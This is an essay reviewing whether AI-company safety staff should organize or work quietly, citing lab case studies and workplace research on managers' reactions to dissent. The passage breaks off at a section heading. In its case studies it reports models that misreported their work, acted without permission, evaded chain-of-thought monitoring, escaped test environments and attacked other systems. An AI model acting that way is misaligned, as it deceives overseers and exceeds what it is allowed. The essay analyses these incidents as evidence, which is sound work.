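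Wiblin also thinks executives are afraid of their staff, but he recommends more outspoken criticism and, occasionally, public resignation. He says companies worry that employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. His example is a draft federal law that Anthropic had been promoting privately. He thought the law would make dangerous training runs very hard for anyone to stop, and that the secrecy had made it hard for insiders to object. Even an insider with good relationships can't give quiet advice about a plan she hasn't heard of. After heavy criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, though Wiblin thought the planned changes still wouldn't let a state halt a training run.

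*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) provides the best evidence that scarce researchers can influence a company. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives had to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to retain top researchers, some of whom receive pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers and other employees said they had helped shift OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized.

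Employees have reason to overstate their part in such changes, and others gave Curi different explanations. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology. Sources close to the companies said that executives had also adapted to a political backlash against AI and to closer scrutiny after safety incidents, and that they now expected some regulation and wanted to shape it. The researchers in Curi's article also argue in public and are among the most sought-after scientists in the world. If they did bring about the changes, that is better evidence of what famous people can achieve by complaining publicly than of how much executives fear an ordinary evaluator.

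### Whether insiders should leave or organize

Elmore's arguments about commercial pressure and corruption lead most naturally to resignation, which she recommends. When asked what would happen if effective altruists left the companies all at once, she said almost nothing would change there, although the movement outside would become clearer and more effective. If she is right about the companies, organizing looks hopeless as well, because a threat to leave has no force against an employer who wouldn't miss the people leaving.

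Another participant was surprised that, in that case, salaries were so high. Someone replied that these employees might help a company make money without making it safer. If so, a union of safety staff would need to recruit the colleagues whose work the company sells. Managers might even welcome the departure of a safety team that kept objecting.

*Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alexander's objection to a strategy he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", under which safety-minded employees quit regardless of their job or their company's merits. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He argues that without one, much of the hope of a good outcome lies with companies that take alignment seriously, and that telling their worried employees to leave reduces that hope. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI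 and supports "Pacing the Frontier", disagrees. He thinks people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to, and should ideally tell everyone else to stop too. He also thinks public resignations work to raise the alarm. Alexander's position depends on insiders having influence, so he can't also claim that they have none to lose.

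Commercial pressure and the fear of losing staff can affect an executive at the same time. If she is preparing to sell shares, she may refuse to delay a release for a month and also fear losing thirty researchers just before the sale. For the same commercial reasons, she might ignore a memo but give in to a credible threat to resign. If so, though, quiet staff already benefit from the possibility that they will resign, even if no one mentions it, because the executive has to guess how many would go.

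A failed campaign could correct her guess. Suppose she thinks that up to 200 people might leave over safety, and an organizing drive recruits only 15. She now has less reason to listen. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* observed that workers often act against dangers to themselves but much less often over matters that don't affect their work directly, such as air pollution. *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* assumes that giving workers more say would make a company less likely to put profit first, but one reply said it isn't obvious that workers will care about safety as much as management does.

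The 1,224 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" suggest that concern has spread well beyond a small faction, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that many prominent researchers signed. But the letter asked only for preparations, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so signing probably carried very little risk for most people. A researcher who went on strike could lose her job and any shares she has yet to earn. Alexander cites no safety strike at a frontier company, and OpenAI's dismissal of three people at once doesn't test his claim that dismissing dozens would hurt the company too much.

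In the discussion under his essay, Shlegeris said he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He said this reasoning doesn't apply to Anthropic, where many others would try to put sensible safety measures in place. The number of concerned staff also matters for organizing. If a company has only ten worried employees, each one's access is harder to replace than it would be at a company with many, but a threat by all ten to leave would frighten managers less.

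## Conditional views and the points in dispute

Shlegeris gives different advice for different companies, and several other people in these debates also think that how much employees lose by speaking up or organizing depends on circumstances. They mention what employees ask for, whether they ask in public, how many take part, how hard they are to replace, and whether executives want the same thing but are afraid to act alone.

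### What employees ask for

Alexander lists possible demands that range from modest to drastic. Staff might ask a company to keep a promise, such as the ones about outside evaluators that companies made in September 2026. In an extreme case, two unions might negotiate the beginnings of a pause and force it on their employers. An executive who refuses the first request has to explain why she is breaking her word, but she can refuse the second by saying it would ruin the company.

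The demand also affects employees' legal position. In the United States, according to Astral Codex Ten, a company can't fire workers for striking over working conditions, but it can fire them for striking over something else. Alexander thinks many safety issues count as working conditions, including audits, whistleblower protection and the size of the safety team. Managers may define the category more narrowly. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that some employees in Google DeepMind's London office, who were soon due to vote, wanted a union agreement that would let them refuse certain military and surveillance projects on ethical grounds. DeepMind argues that employees can negotiate only over holiday pay and hours. British law applies there, so the dispute doesn't test Alexander's claim about American law, but it suggests that managers will resist hardest when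 staff want a say over what the company builds.

In the discussion under Bagiński and Buteau's post, Nanda wrote that if someone thinks a ban on AGI is the most important thing to push for, he saw no great reason for them to work at a frontier company. People who prefer gradual improvements, he wrote, need their managers' goodwill and may be unwise to risk it. His main opponent didn't accept that speaking out makes sense only for people who expect a ban. He thought decision-makers who understood the danger would respond a little more sensibly in many ways, even if they never stopped development.

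### Whether they ask in public

In the same discussion, a former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind said he used to share Nanda's preference for internal memos over public statements but had changed his mind. He had come to think that very few people judge for themselves which opinions would embarrass a company, and that most copy everyone else's caution. He thought quiet persuasion therefore does little in the long run and may even strengthen the taboo, while a few people who speak honestly can weaken it. He suggested that employees look for things to do that would make the company look clearly unjust if it fired them, so that even the punishment would help their cause.

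His main example was Washington, where he thought quiet influence had mattered little once ChatGPT changed the debate. Another participant replied that ChatGPT had changed minds by showing people what the technology could do, and that this was no evidence that a few brave people can do the same. This participant thought the 2023 public letters on AI risk would be a better test, but didn't know how much effect they had.

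Events at DeepMind offer some support for going public. Sofia Liguori, a researcher there, resigned because she thought the company's military contracts didn't require enough human oversight of automated killing. She also published the terms of her employment contract, which barred her for life from criticizing DeepMind. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend such contracts, and employees say that managers have been "timid" about opposing the union, perhaps because of the bad publicity. But these employees support the union, and managers may have had other reasons for caution before a vote. Managers still tried to discourage people from joining, at first by claiming that unions are undemocratic. They could also be polite to organizers while telling staff less about the next model.

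### How many take part and how hard they are to replace

Nanda would have been shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of AI company employees had called for a complete halt, and he doubted that a handful would matter when famous scientists were already calling for one. His opponent thought that even 12 respected people inside one company could gradually change which opinions their colleagues considered reasonable. They were thinking of different audiences. A few researchers add little to a public debate that already includes Nobel laureates, but their colleagues know them and may have trusted their technical judgment for years.

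The size of the group also matters, because a company can stop consulting five people who signed a letter but can't easily do the same to half of its researchers. So a small, visible group may run the greatest risk, unless its members are very hard to replace. The union at DeepMind's London office would negotiate for 1,200 people. Steinhorn reports that the company has had no layoffs in years because it worries about losing staff, and that new employees would be very hard to train because the technology changes so fast.

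Safety staff may be easier to replace, at least in the eyes of outsiders. Nanda's opponent thought policymakers would be much more likely to see that something was wrong if all alignment researchers resigned together. Nanda said that many other employees work on getting models to do what users want, that most of them don't think much about AGI and wouldn't quit, and that a company could easily present their work to policymakers as alignment research. If he is right, a strike by safety staff alone would be weaker than one that included engineers who train the models.

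### When executives want the same thing

Some chief executives say they would like to slow down too. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), described how executives' own calls for a slowdown had added to the public attention that followed Coxon's resignation. Wiblin thinks pressure on AI companies has worked remarkably well for the little effort people have put into it, partly because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing. An executive who wants to slow down can show her board a staff letter as a reason for caution, and she has little motive to punish the people who signed it. This would help explain why some executives endorsed staff letters.

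But an executive who wants every company to slow down may still resent a strike that slows only hers. Alexander's idea of a deal between the employees of two companies is meant to solve this problem. It would work only if staff at both companies were organized and each chief executive believed that the other company's employees would carry out their threat.

Executives may also agree with a request but distrust the person making it. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 published a letter urging it to keep working with outside safety organizations. According to KJZZ, OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations but stood by the dismissals.

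### The radical flank effect

Organizers might also change how managers see colleagues who don't join them. Social movement researchers call this the radical flank effect, where the radical flank is a group with more extreme aims or methods than the rest of the movement. The effect is positive if the radicals make moderates look reasonable by comparison and so win them support, and negative if people blame the moderates for what the radicals do. Nanda worries about a negative effect, in which managers will see all safety researchers as troublemakers.

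The sociologist Herbert Haines studied the effect in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream* (1988), which Morgan (1990) reviewed in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. Haines ranked seven American civil rights organizations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, and compared how much money each received between 1952 and 1970 from outsiders such as foundations, churches, companies and the government. Donations to the moderates generally rose from 1957, whereas they should have fallen as the radicals became more prominent if the radicals were hurting the moderates. The two most radical organizations generally received less after 1965. Haines concluded that white donors had supported the moderates because they disliked the alternative. He also noted that many Black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual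 change during the period of crisis in which Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and other laws that moderates had long wanted.

The evidence for this is incomplete. Morgan pointed out that 46 percent of the income figures were estimated or missing, and that Haines had no figures for the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, although his argument relied partly on their growing appeal. Donations might also have risen because the whole movement had become more popular. Historical data like these can't easily show which came first, since a group may turn to radical methods because moderates are already winning most of the public's support.

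*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided that problem by controlling what people read. In two online experiments, each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first group had either a moderate or a radical agenda and used either moderate or radical tactics. The description of the second group, a moderate one, was the same for everybody, so any difference in how people saw it came from what they had read about the first.

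The first experiment, with 1,116 participants, concerned animal rights. In the radical version, activists blocked traffic and doused streets and meat trucks with animals' blood and entrails. In the moderate version, they held marches and teach-ins. Average support for the second group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who read about radical tactics and 5.01 among those who read about moderate ones. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, concerned climate change, and its radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the second group was 73.2 out of 100 after radical tactics and 69.3 after moderate ones. People's stated willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions was also higher after radical tactics, at 53.1 compared with 48.9.

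These gains are real but small, about one seventh of a standard deviation in each experiment. Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them, which averaged 2.99 in the first experiment, compared with 3.94 when the group was peaceful. The first group's agenda made no significant difference to support for the second group in either experiment. Participants seem to have reacted to the activists' tactics and largely ignored the extent of their demands.

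### Why this may not apply to employees of one company

Unlike the participants, who risked nothing by preferring one group to another, a manager who shows a researcher an unreleased model takes a risk. After reading a staff coalition's demands, she might find a quiet researcher's proposals more reasonable than before and still keep the test results from him, because she can't tell from a sensible proposal whether its author will leak.

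Participants could also tell the two groups apart, since they had different names and separate descriptions. A manager often can't tell who on a team supports the organizers. Simpson and colleagues warn that if opponents convince people that the two groups are really one, the positive effect could shrink or reverse. They also think their design may have favored a positive effect, because people read about the second group soon after the first. With more time in between, people's opinion of the radicals might be more likely to affect their opinion of the moderates, and managers usually judge staff over months or years.

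The tactics also differ. Most people would consider a letter or even a strike much milder than throwing stones, so the contrast with quiet colleagues would be weaker. And if agendas matter as little as they did in the experiments, employees who politely ask for a total halt won't much help colleagues who politely ask for more computing power.

Haines's donors resemble executives more closely than the participants do, because they controlled money that moderates needed. An executive who fears a union might give the safety team more chips, hoping fewer people will join it. The effect may also be stronger when the radicals work outside the company. Managers are unlikely to confuse an activist who wants to shut the company down with their own evaluators, so campaigners like Elmore might make safety staff look more reasonable without making managers trust them less.

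### A break-even calculation

All these considerations affect either what staff lose by organizing or what they gain, and a simple formula can combine them. Let I be the influence that safety staff have when they work quietly. Let p be the chance that managers stop trusting them if they organize, and p0 the chance that managers would stop trusting them anyway, perhaps in a reorganization or after a quarrel with one employee. Let d be the share of their influence that staff lose when managers stop trusting them.

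If staff stay quiet, they can expect to keep I − p0 × d × I. If they organize, they can expect to keep I − p × d × I, plus whatever they gain by organizing. Organizing therefore pays if its expected gain is greater than

(p − p0) × d × I.

The gain and the quantity *I* have to be in the same units. Suppose one point is worth as much as getting one modest safeguard adopted, and organizing has an expected gain of 3 points, for example a 30 percent chance of a concession worth 10 points. The numbers in this table are invented and don't estimate conditions at any company.

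| Quiet influence (I) | Share lost (d) | Chance of backlash if staff organize (p) | Chance if they don't (p0) | Expected cost | Result with a gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | Organizing loses |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | Organizing pays |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | Organizing pays |

The second row differs from the first only in that staff had a 30 percent chance of losing managers' trust even if they stayed quiet. Someone who thought these two rows equally likely would expect a cost of 2.8, slightly less than the gain. Two people who disagree only a little about p0 could therefore give opposite advice. In the first row, organizing would break even if the chance of a backlash were 37.5 percent instead of 50, or if staff would lose 60 percent of their influence instead of 80.

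Organizing can even protect the influence that staff already have. If managers treat organized staff more carefully than they otherwise would, because they fear bad publicity or a lawsuit, then p is lower than p0.

The formula is too simple in some ways. It uses the same d whether staff organize or not, although managers might punish organizers more severely. It ignores what individuals risk, such as their jobs and shares, and any harm to applicants at other companies. It also compares organizing now with never organizing, but many people who urge patience want to organize later. If Alexander is right that automation could soon make researchers easier to replace, staff who wait may have less influence to protect and less power to win anything.

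### What the evidence would need to settle

The two sides disagree about the values in the formula. Nanda thinks I is large enough to protect and that public pressure raises p. Elmore puts I near zero, but on her view organizing wouldn't gain much either. Alexander accepts that quiet staff have some influence, but he expects organizing to gain a lot and companies to be too afraid of losing researchers to punish many of them. People who think companies also get rid of quiet critics are making a claim about p0. Four questions would help decide who is right.

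- How much have safety staff changed by working quietly? The best evidence would be decisions that went differently because of their advice, leaving out anything that executives would have done for commercial reasons. A small safeguard could count for a lot if it removed a serious danger.
- Does organizing make a backlash more likely? A case in which staff organized and then lost access isn't enough, because they might have lost it anyway. It would be better to compare them with similar teams that stayed quiet. Neither OpenAI's explanation for dismissing the three researchers nor their own involves organizing, so p0 is probably not zero.
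- How much do staff lose in a backlash, and who loses it? Losing permission to talk to journalists is much less serious than losing access to unreleased models. It also matters whether colleagues who didn't take part lose as much as the organizers, and whether managers' trust returns.
- What do organizers gain? A concession counts only if managers wouldn't have made it without the pressure, which is hard to establish when executives already agreed with the request or faced new laws at the same time. A promise is worth less than a change that the company has actually carried out.

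## What quiet work inside AI companies has changed

Insiders seem to have had some effect on how AI companies test, delay and describe particular models. They have seldom won chips, money or time that executives thought they needed to keep up with rivals. This conclusion rests on a few cases, nearly all at OpenAI, and in most of them something other than staff advice could also explain the company's actions.

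### Testing before release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. During those seven months, its staff and more than 50 outside experts tried to provoke the model into harmful answers, and staff trained it to refuse many of the requests that had produced them. In the GPT-4 system card, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had taken this long partly because it worried about setting off a race among developers.

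Safety and commercial motives mostly aligned, since the same months of work also made GPT-4 more useful to customers. They conflicted over further delay. Forecasters recruited by OpenAI expected a slower race if the company waited another six months and launched more quietly, but it did neither. Microsoft, its main investor, put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before the official release. Nobody outside the company knows how long a delay the safety staff had asked for.

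Safety tests had a more visible result on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was meant to carry out long tasks in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex with little supervision. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), the safety team found that it sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

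OpenAI cancelled the launch through its ordinary pre-release testing and review. It did so a day before its developer conference, even though the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks. OpenAI kept the underlying model and, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026), planned to go on refining it.

Executives had other reasons for caution that week. On 20 September an agent running on a different model had bypassed network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable systems. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also reports that an experimental OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health database, and that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had just called for slower development.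 A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product for customers who leave it unsupervised. Still, without the tests executives would have had no specific fault to act on, so the safety team probably deserves a good part of the credit.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, also gave OpenAI credit but objected that a private company shouldn't make such a decision. The same executives could have decided the other way, and by November they had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This seems related to the fault that had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may have been milder.

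### The proposal to keep models' reasoning readable

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other models can read these steps to catch a model planning something harmful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues warned that this way of monitoring models might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. Korbak and Balesni later joined OpenAI.

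GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows what they were worried about. In a conventional model, information passes through the layers once for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Astra has "recurrent depth", which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model can compute more before it writes anything. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a 100-layer model looped twice might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while needing less memory. But recurrent depth also leaves less written reasoning for people to read. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, and in one independent test Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model.

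That summer Balesni posted a link in an OpenAI Slack channel to a proposal against such designs by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. The channel's two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), Balesni and others had written their own version by August, which asked companies to agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's reasoning. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. This was a mild form of organized pressure, though of the private kind Nanda recommends.

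The proposal almost certainly came too late for Astra, whose design OpenAI must have settled earlier. Pachocki said publicly that he too worried about monitorability, but he played down the change, writing that the depth of computation in OpenAI's models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His essay *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, Balesni, Korbak and their colleague Jasmine Wang, had all pressed for an industry commitment. The reasons for their dismissal are disputed.

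Two publications followed in November. The first was OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which lists Korbak as an author, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI, and Pachocki as an adviser. The researchers measured how hard a model is to monitor indirectly, by testing how well it reasons without writing anything down and how far it can control what it writes. Better text prediction during pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and some design changes made models better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase their control over what they write. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

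On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures that AI companies usually keep secret. They show how well OpenAI's models predict the next token in text the models haven't seen before, in this case a fixed sample of the company's own code. The measure, log-perplexity, is

−(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, 0.99 corresponds to an average (geometric mean) probability of 37 percent for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47 percent.

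Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on this measure, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring. His example of a milestone, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The first of the two November publications found that lower perplexity helps models reason without writing anything down, so a limit on how low perplexity can go would also slow the loss of readable reasoning.

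It is unclear whether the staff proposal brought this about. Pachocki belonged to the channel where Balesni posted the link, and his limits address the same worry. But OpenAI had endorsed chain-of-thought monitoring in 2025, before the proposal existed, and Pachocki cited Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing down as a reason to publish. The staff also asked companies to avoid designs that hide reasoning, whereas his limits would restrict how far models advance before better monitoring exists, and would depend on agreement from rivals. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026) questions whether rivals will agree, and notes that scores are hard to compare between companies that train on different data.

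OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Staff may have helped bring about unusual openness about the problem, but the models kept changing in the way the staff had warned against.

### Computing power for the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company publicly promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

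The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold over the next four years, the team's share would fall to 2 percent. This may be why the commenter on Shlegeris's essay thought 3 percent would be more than OpenAI had promised.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its Superalignment team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised amount. Leike, on resigning, wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Chips were scarce, and OpenAI needed them to meet demand for ChatGPT. The team also lost much of its protection in November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then regretted it. These circumstances make the refusals easier to understand,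 but a team that loses its budget whenever chips are scarce or its patron falls out with the chief executive has little quiet influence.

### Teams that OpenAI disbanded

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders left, and moved the remaining members to other research groups. In October 2024 it disbanded Miles Brundage's policy team, AGI Readiness. The Mission Alignment team, about half a dozen people, was formed in September 2024 to explain the company's mission to staff and the public, and lasted until February 2026. Platformer reported that OpenAI moved its members to other work and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. The company called this a routine reorganization.

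Disbanding three teams in under two years is a poor record, but it doesn't necessarily mean the work was abandoned. Two of the three closed when their leaders resigned, and researchers inside a product group may influence more decisions than a separate team does. OpenAI has also assigned more people to safety since. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the documented weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, through new hiring and transfers.

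However, that figure comes from the company itself and measures effort, not whether anyone took the researchers' advice. The growth also sped up after July, when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had been asking for more safety work long before then, so the attack probably persuaded executives when those requests had not.

### Years of security warnings

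Some of the clearest failures concern computer security. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (The New York Times, 2026) describes emails, seen by its reporters, that two OpenAI employees sent top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face. The employees worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the executives added no security measures.

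*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by NDTV, cites five people familiar with the matter who said staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Most of the company's code sat in one shared repository, so anyone with access to it could see the details of many unrelated projects. Three of the people said OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as the sandboxes in which researchers test models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher, wrote a memo in 2023 about the danger of Chinese spying and shared it with some board members after a hacker broke into the company's Slack.

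These employees used almost every quiet channel, from emails to board members, and some concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI disputes this account and says it invests heavily in security, keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories, has restricted access to that work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security, according to one of Reuters' sources.

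August was a month after both the attack on Hugging Face and a break-in to OpenAI's systems by researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm. The earlier warnings may still have helped by giving managers a list of things to fix once they wanted to fix them. If so, quiet advice can matter years after executives ignore it, but advice followed only after a disaster comes too late if the damage can't be repaired.

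The security changes also make backlash harder to recognize. Some employees had asked for tighter limits on who could see what. When OpenAI imposes such limits and a safety researcher loses access to a project, the cause may be distrust of her team or a precaution her own colleagues recommended.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. A new version removed that pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the pledge, the company relies more on published safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

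Competition is the obvious explanation for the pledge's removal. The safety staff's advice isn't public, and they may have disagreed with each other. Some might have fought to keep the pledge, while others might have accepted its removal because they shared the fear of less careful rivals that Coxon described. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research, announced his resignation 15 days before the change, but he didn't mention the policy as his reason. The case is therefore weak evidence that executives ignored their staff. It is better evidence that companies can drop written commitments, which employees might have hoped would hold even if they lost an argument.

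By the autumn, Amodei was calling for a slower pace across the industry. But in the filing for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

### Why the record is biased toward failure

Most successful quiet advice leaves no public trace. If an engineer persuades a colleague to add a monitor before a test, neither has a reason to tell a journalist, and both may have promised not to. An employee whose proposal fails is more likely to resign, and to explain why once OpenAI and other companies stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements. Reporters also look for warnings after an accident, so if twenty employees each warn of a different danger and one comes true, only that warning is likely to reach a newspaper.

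Outsiders can greatly underestimate how often quiet requests succeed. Suppose staff make 100 requests and the company grants 40. If outsiders hear about one in 20 of the successes and one in four of the failures, they will know of 2 successes and 15 failures, and will put the success rate at about 12 percent instead of 40. These figures are invented, but anyone who estimates influence from resignations and leaked emails is making this mistake to some degree.

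Two things work against this bias. Companies like to publicize safety decisions that reflect well on them, and Jain discussed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra with a newspaper. Employees can also take credit for a choice that their managers would have made anyway. These probably don't cancel out the bias for small requests, which are the easiest to grant and the least likely to make the news. The bias matters less for the largest requests, since outsiders would notice if a company had stopped training for a year because its staff asked, or given a fifth of its chips to alignment research.

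### Whether safety staff in senior posts do better

Several of Anthropic's founders worked on safety at OpenAI, and Leike has led alignment research at Anthropic since he left OpenAI. This seems to have made Anthropic more open to outside checks. In the autumn of 2026 it agreed to give people from METR "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, The Wall Street Journal reported, though it excluded model architectures, the designs that OpenAI's staff had been arguing about. OpenAI had allowed METR only a limited inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had argued inside OpenAI that METR wouldn't get enough access.

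Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI group. Safety staff have had no place among Meta's leaders comparable to the one they have at Anthropic. But The New York Times notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems. Safety staff in high positions evidently didn't prevent this at Anthropic, nor did they save its pledge to pause.

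Seniority had its limits at OpenAI too. Sutskever was a co-founder, chief scientist and board member when the company promised his team computing power, and the team still went short. Senior safety staff also have duties to the company that can conflict with what other safety staff want. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outside groups couldn't see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak wanted METR to see more.

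The effect of safety staff holding senior posts is hard to separate from the effect of the people a company attracts. Someone who worries about AI risk is more likely to apply to Anthropic, and customers and recruits expect it to be careful, so its executives might listen to safety staff even if none of them held a senior job. OpenAI between July and November 2023 comes closer to a test, because Sutskever's standing changed much faster than its workforce did. His team's difficulties fit the idea that safety staff depend heavily on a respected ally near the top, but the shortage of chips hit at the same time and could also explain them.

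## Research on how managers treat employees who speak up

The public record at AI companies can't show whether organizing makes managers trust safety staff less, because almost every case has several possible causes. Researchers have studied the same problem in other workplaces using surveys, experiments and legal records. They have found that managers often think less of employees who challenge them, and that employees who expose serious wrongdoing often suffer serious harm as a result. They know less about employees who act together, and almost nothing about whether managers turn against colleagues who took no part, although the case against organizing depends on managers doing so.

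### How managers rate people who challenge them

Studies of ordinary workplaces often distinguish challenging voice, when an employee tries to change a policy or practice, from supportive voice, when she defends one. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) found that managers saw employees who used more challenging voice as worse performers.

Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarizes three studies by the same researcher. The first surveyed 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, and the supervisors gave better ratings to managers who spoke up in support of existing practice. In the second, 45 business students and working professionals played a manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported existing practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less willing to take up the challenger's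 ideas. The third put 204 undergraduates into teams of four to plan how to supply a new music department for a small chain of bookstores. Members who challenged tended to get lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

The restaurant study involved real jobs, but it can't rule out that weaker managers complained more. The experiments avoid that problem because only the employee's behavior varied, but participants didn't have to work with the challenger afterward.

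Two more recent studies measured something closer to insider influence: how willing leaders are to empower the people under them, which roughly means giving them more authority and a larger part in decisions. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) reports that Troy Smith, Bradley Kirkman and colleagues first surveyed 315 pairs of leaders and followers in China three times over six weeks. They then asked 528 American adults to imagine being a corporate leader, and varied how the employee in the scenario behaved. In both studies, leaders gave less power to employees who challenged them and more to employees who supported them.

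Leaders saw employees who challenged them as threats to their leadership and took support as a sign that the employee shared their goals. If executives at AI companies react the same way, safety staff could lose access even if no one suspects them of leaking. An executive who reads a letter saying her company is moving too fast learns that the signatories' goals differ from hers.

Burris et al. (2022) describe two conflicting lines of research. In one, supervisors reward employees who speak up because they see it as extra effort for the organization's benefit. In the other, supervisors feel threatened by employees who speak up, question their loyalty, and rate them lower even when their suggestions might improve measurable results.

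Part of the answer may be that managers and employees disagree about who has spoken up. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, which Burris wrote with two colleagues, compared managers' and employees' accounts in a restaurant chain. Employees who believed they spoke up more than their managers thought they did got lower ratings, and the company was more likely to dismiss them. A researcher may be sure she has warned her managers many times, while they remember only a few complaints.

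The way researchers measure managers' reactions is also a problem. Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) reviewed 163 articles containing 238 studies of what happens after employees speak up in *Voice Echoes*. They point out that Burris's questions about whether a manager endorses an idea, which other researchers have since used, mix the manager's opinion of the idea with willingness to act on it.

### What makes managers more or less tolerant

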